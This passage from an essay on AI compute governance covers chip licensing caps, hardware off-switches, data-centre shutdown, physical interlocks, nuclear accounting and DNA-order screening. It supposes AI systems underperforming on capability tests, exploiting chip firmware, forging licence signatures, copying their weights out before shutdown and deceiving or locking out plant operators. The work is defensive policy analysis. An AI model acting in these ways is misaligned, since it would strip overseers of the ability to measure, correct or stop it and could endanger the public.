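A regulator can keep lowering the cap. If the computation needed for a given ability halves every eight months, the regulator would have to divide the cap by about 180 over five years to hold ability constant, lowering it from 10²⁶ to roughly 5.5 × 10²³. Many more companies and universities would then need permission, and the regulator would have to keep measuring a rate that developers have reasons not to disclose.

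Petrie and colleagues describe how developers could also get around a cap by training several networks separately, each under the limit, and then combining them into a larger system. They expect such a system to perform worse than one large network, so a lower limit could partly counter this workaround. A cap on training also doesn't limit how long a finished model can work on a problem, which is one reason to cap the computation used to run models as well.

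Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips could instead test a model during training and stop the training if it scored above a set level. This would limit the model's abilities more directly. But it would depend on the test result, and they acknowledge that nobody has solved the problem of developers training models to underperform on tests.

### Old chips, hidden buildings and stolen keys

Millions of chips already in use lack these mechanisms. Petrie hopes to reach some of them with a firmware update, which governments could require or manufacturers could make a condition of the warranty or of future purchases. That might work for a large cloud company, but a smuggler doesn't expect a warranty and can choose not to install the update. The problem should shrink as newer chips outperform the old ones, but only over several years.

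A government could also secretly build a data centre with unrestricted chips, though one large enough for frontier training would be hard to hide. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, 100,000 of them draw 140 megawatts, more than 100,000 American homes do. Petrie and colleagues also propose that inspectors monitor the chip factories and register every powerful chip. But hiding becomes easier as training becomes more efficient. If the computation needed halves every eight months, then after two years a developer could train an equally capable model in the same time with 12,500 chips and 17.5 megawatts.

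If states could detect cheating quickly, would they still cheat? Petrie and colleagues use a simple model to work out when an agreement would hold. Suppose that a cheater has at most a 75% chance of winning the race, that a race has at least a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, and that no state values victory at more than 1.5 times the existing balance of power. If losing is worth nothing, cheating is then worth at most

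0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5 ≈ 1.01

times as much as keeping the agreement, which is about break-even. A state that thinks catastrophe is less likely than that, or wants victory more, has a reason to cheat.

The mechanism itself may also be insecure. CNAS warns that commercial versions of these technologies generally aren't designed to resist a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip, and estimates that leading companies would need 18 months to four years to harden them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that existing techniques could in principle stop companies that want to avoid fees or reporting, but better-funded groups could realistically attack the hardware. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across each chip, so that disabling one would achieve little.

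A more capable AI system makes some of these attacks easier. It could find a firmware flaw that can be exploited on every chip of the same type, and Petrie notes that a single flawed release stays exploitable on any chip whose owner never installs the fix. The licence also depends on a signature scheme that nobody can break, and the attack on HAWK shows that AI can find weaknesses in such schemes. Anyone who can forge the regulator's signature can issue unlimited licences. The regulator can guard against theft of its key by requiring several signatures, but this doesn't help if the scheme itself is broken.

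### Who controls the licences

A government that can refuse licences to a dangerous project can also refuse them to a rival country or a political opponent. Foreign buyers already worry about this. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over alleged back doors in its H20 chip. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* warns that buyers in Asia, the Middle East and parts of Europe may turn to other suppliers if they associate American chips with built-in enforcement. The chips they buy instead might have no controls.

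Petrie and colleagues would have several governments share control. If every government had to sign each licence, any one of them could shut down everybody's chips by refusing, but if one signature were enough, any one of them could keep a dangerous project running. Petrie mentions a two-thirds rule as a possible compromise. With nine governments, six could then approve renewals and four could block them.

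Another safeguard is a set of permitted uses that no government can revoke, such as running an approved model or working with a small group of chips. But if an approved model later turns out to be dangerous, nobody can withdraw the permission. Countries could also use the chips only to verify what others are doing, without the power to stop it. Governments would then have much less power to abuse, but a developer that ignores the agreement could continue until someone intervenes in another way.

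### Cutting the power

Licences can stop chips in many places, but only when they expire. Cutting the power to a data centre takes seconds and stops every model running there. The building's operator can do this by opening the main breakers and disconnecting the batteries and generators that normally take over when the grid fails. The developer may be renting the computers, in which case it may have to ask the owner to cut the power, and the owner has other customers in the same building.

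Outsiders have less control than developers. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to completely shut down the copies they controlled, but not copies held by others. The governor vetoed it, and SB 53, which California later adopted, has no such requirement.

An emergency shutdown prevents a model from escaping only if operators detect the problem, decide to act and cut the power before the model has copied itself. Two terabytes of weights can leave through a connection of one gigabyte per second in about 33 minutes. OpenAI took a week to notice the Hugging Face breach, which would be enough time to send out 300 copies at that rate. A faster switch would not have shortened that delay. A physical limit on outgoing data helps much more because it slows the copying.

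Shutting down a model achieves little once a copy is running elsewhere. Companies also distribute popular models across many data centres, and nobody can recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded. Running one copy takes far fewer chips than training the model, perhaps only a few servers' worth, so limits on chips would not reliably stop an escaped model. They would make it harder for that model to run a million copies or train a much more capable successor.

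### Barriers that don't need to understand the threat

Many kinds of physical harm require something that other people already guard. Some of those safeguards work without recognising an attack. A pressure relief valve, for example, can be as simple as a spring that holds a disc closed over an opening in a tank. It opens when

*pressure* × *area of the disc* > *force of the spring*.

If the disc has an area of 5 square centimetres and the spring pushes on it with 500 newtons, the valve opens at 10 bar above the outside pressure. An AI system that controls the plant can raise the pressure, falsify the readings or lock out the operators, but none of this changes the spring's force. For the same reason, engineers use mechanical interlocks, such as a door that physically disconnects a machine's power when someone opens it.

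The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine from the 1980s, used software in place of some of the hardware interlocks on earlier models. Between 1985 and 1987, it gave six patients massive overdoses, and some of them died. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner investigated the accidents and found that an earlier model had one of the same software faults, but its hardware interlocks had kept the fault from injuring anyone.

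An interlock protects only against the hazard its designers had in mind, and only while it is in place. A relief valve does nothing about a toxic leak, and a maintenance worker following a computer-generated work order can remove it. Adding such devices throughout industry would also be slow and expensive, since engineers have to design them for each type of machine. Still, they are worth the money where one machine could kill many people, because they also protect against ordinary accidents.

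Custody of nuclear material works in a similar way. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and even a perfect design can't produce an explosion without either. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a weapon. Its inspectors don't have to know what anyone is planning. They can compare the material that should be in a plant with the material they find:

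*missing* = *opening stock* + *received* − *shipped* − *closing stock*.

The measurements have errors, however. If a plant handles eight tonnes of plutonium a year and its operators can account for it only to within 1%, 80 kilograms could go missing without being noticed in the accounts, so inspectors also rely on seals, cameras and guards. An AI system could try to deceive or persuade the people involved, or help a state produce new material, but enriching uranium requires a large plant that other states might detect.

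### When someone has to recognise the danger

Many commercial suppliers of custom-made DNA check each order before making it. They compare the sequence with known dangerous ones and check who the customer is. These checks are worth doing because they can stop a person who has only a known recipe, and the supplier doesn't need access to the AI system that may have helped that person.

But screening works only if the supplier recognises the danger, so it has much the same weakness as a capability evaluation. The supplier checks orders against a database of sequences that experts already know to be dangerous. Researchers have found that screening software could miss some sequences that AI tools had altered, and suppliers have since updated the software. The updates fix known gaps, but a more capable system may design something that resembles nothing in the database. A buyer can also avoid the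 check entirely by ordering from a supplier that doesn't screen.

Checking the customer helps because the supplier doesn't have to predict what an unfamiliar sequence will do. A supplier could ship only to established laboratories and keep records of every order, though it would still have to spot false identities and dishonest employees. It could also make only sequences from an approved list. To get a harmful sequence from that supplier, even a superintelligent system would have to corrupt the list or find a harmful use for something already on it. But this rule would severely restrict research, since much of biology involves making sequences that nobody has made before.
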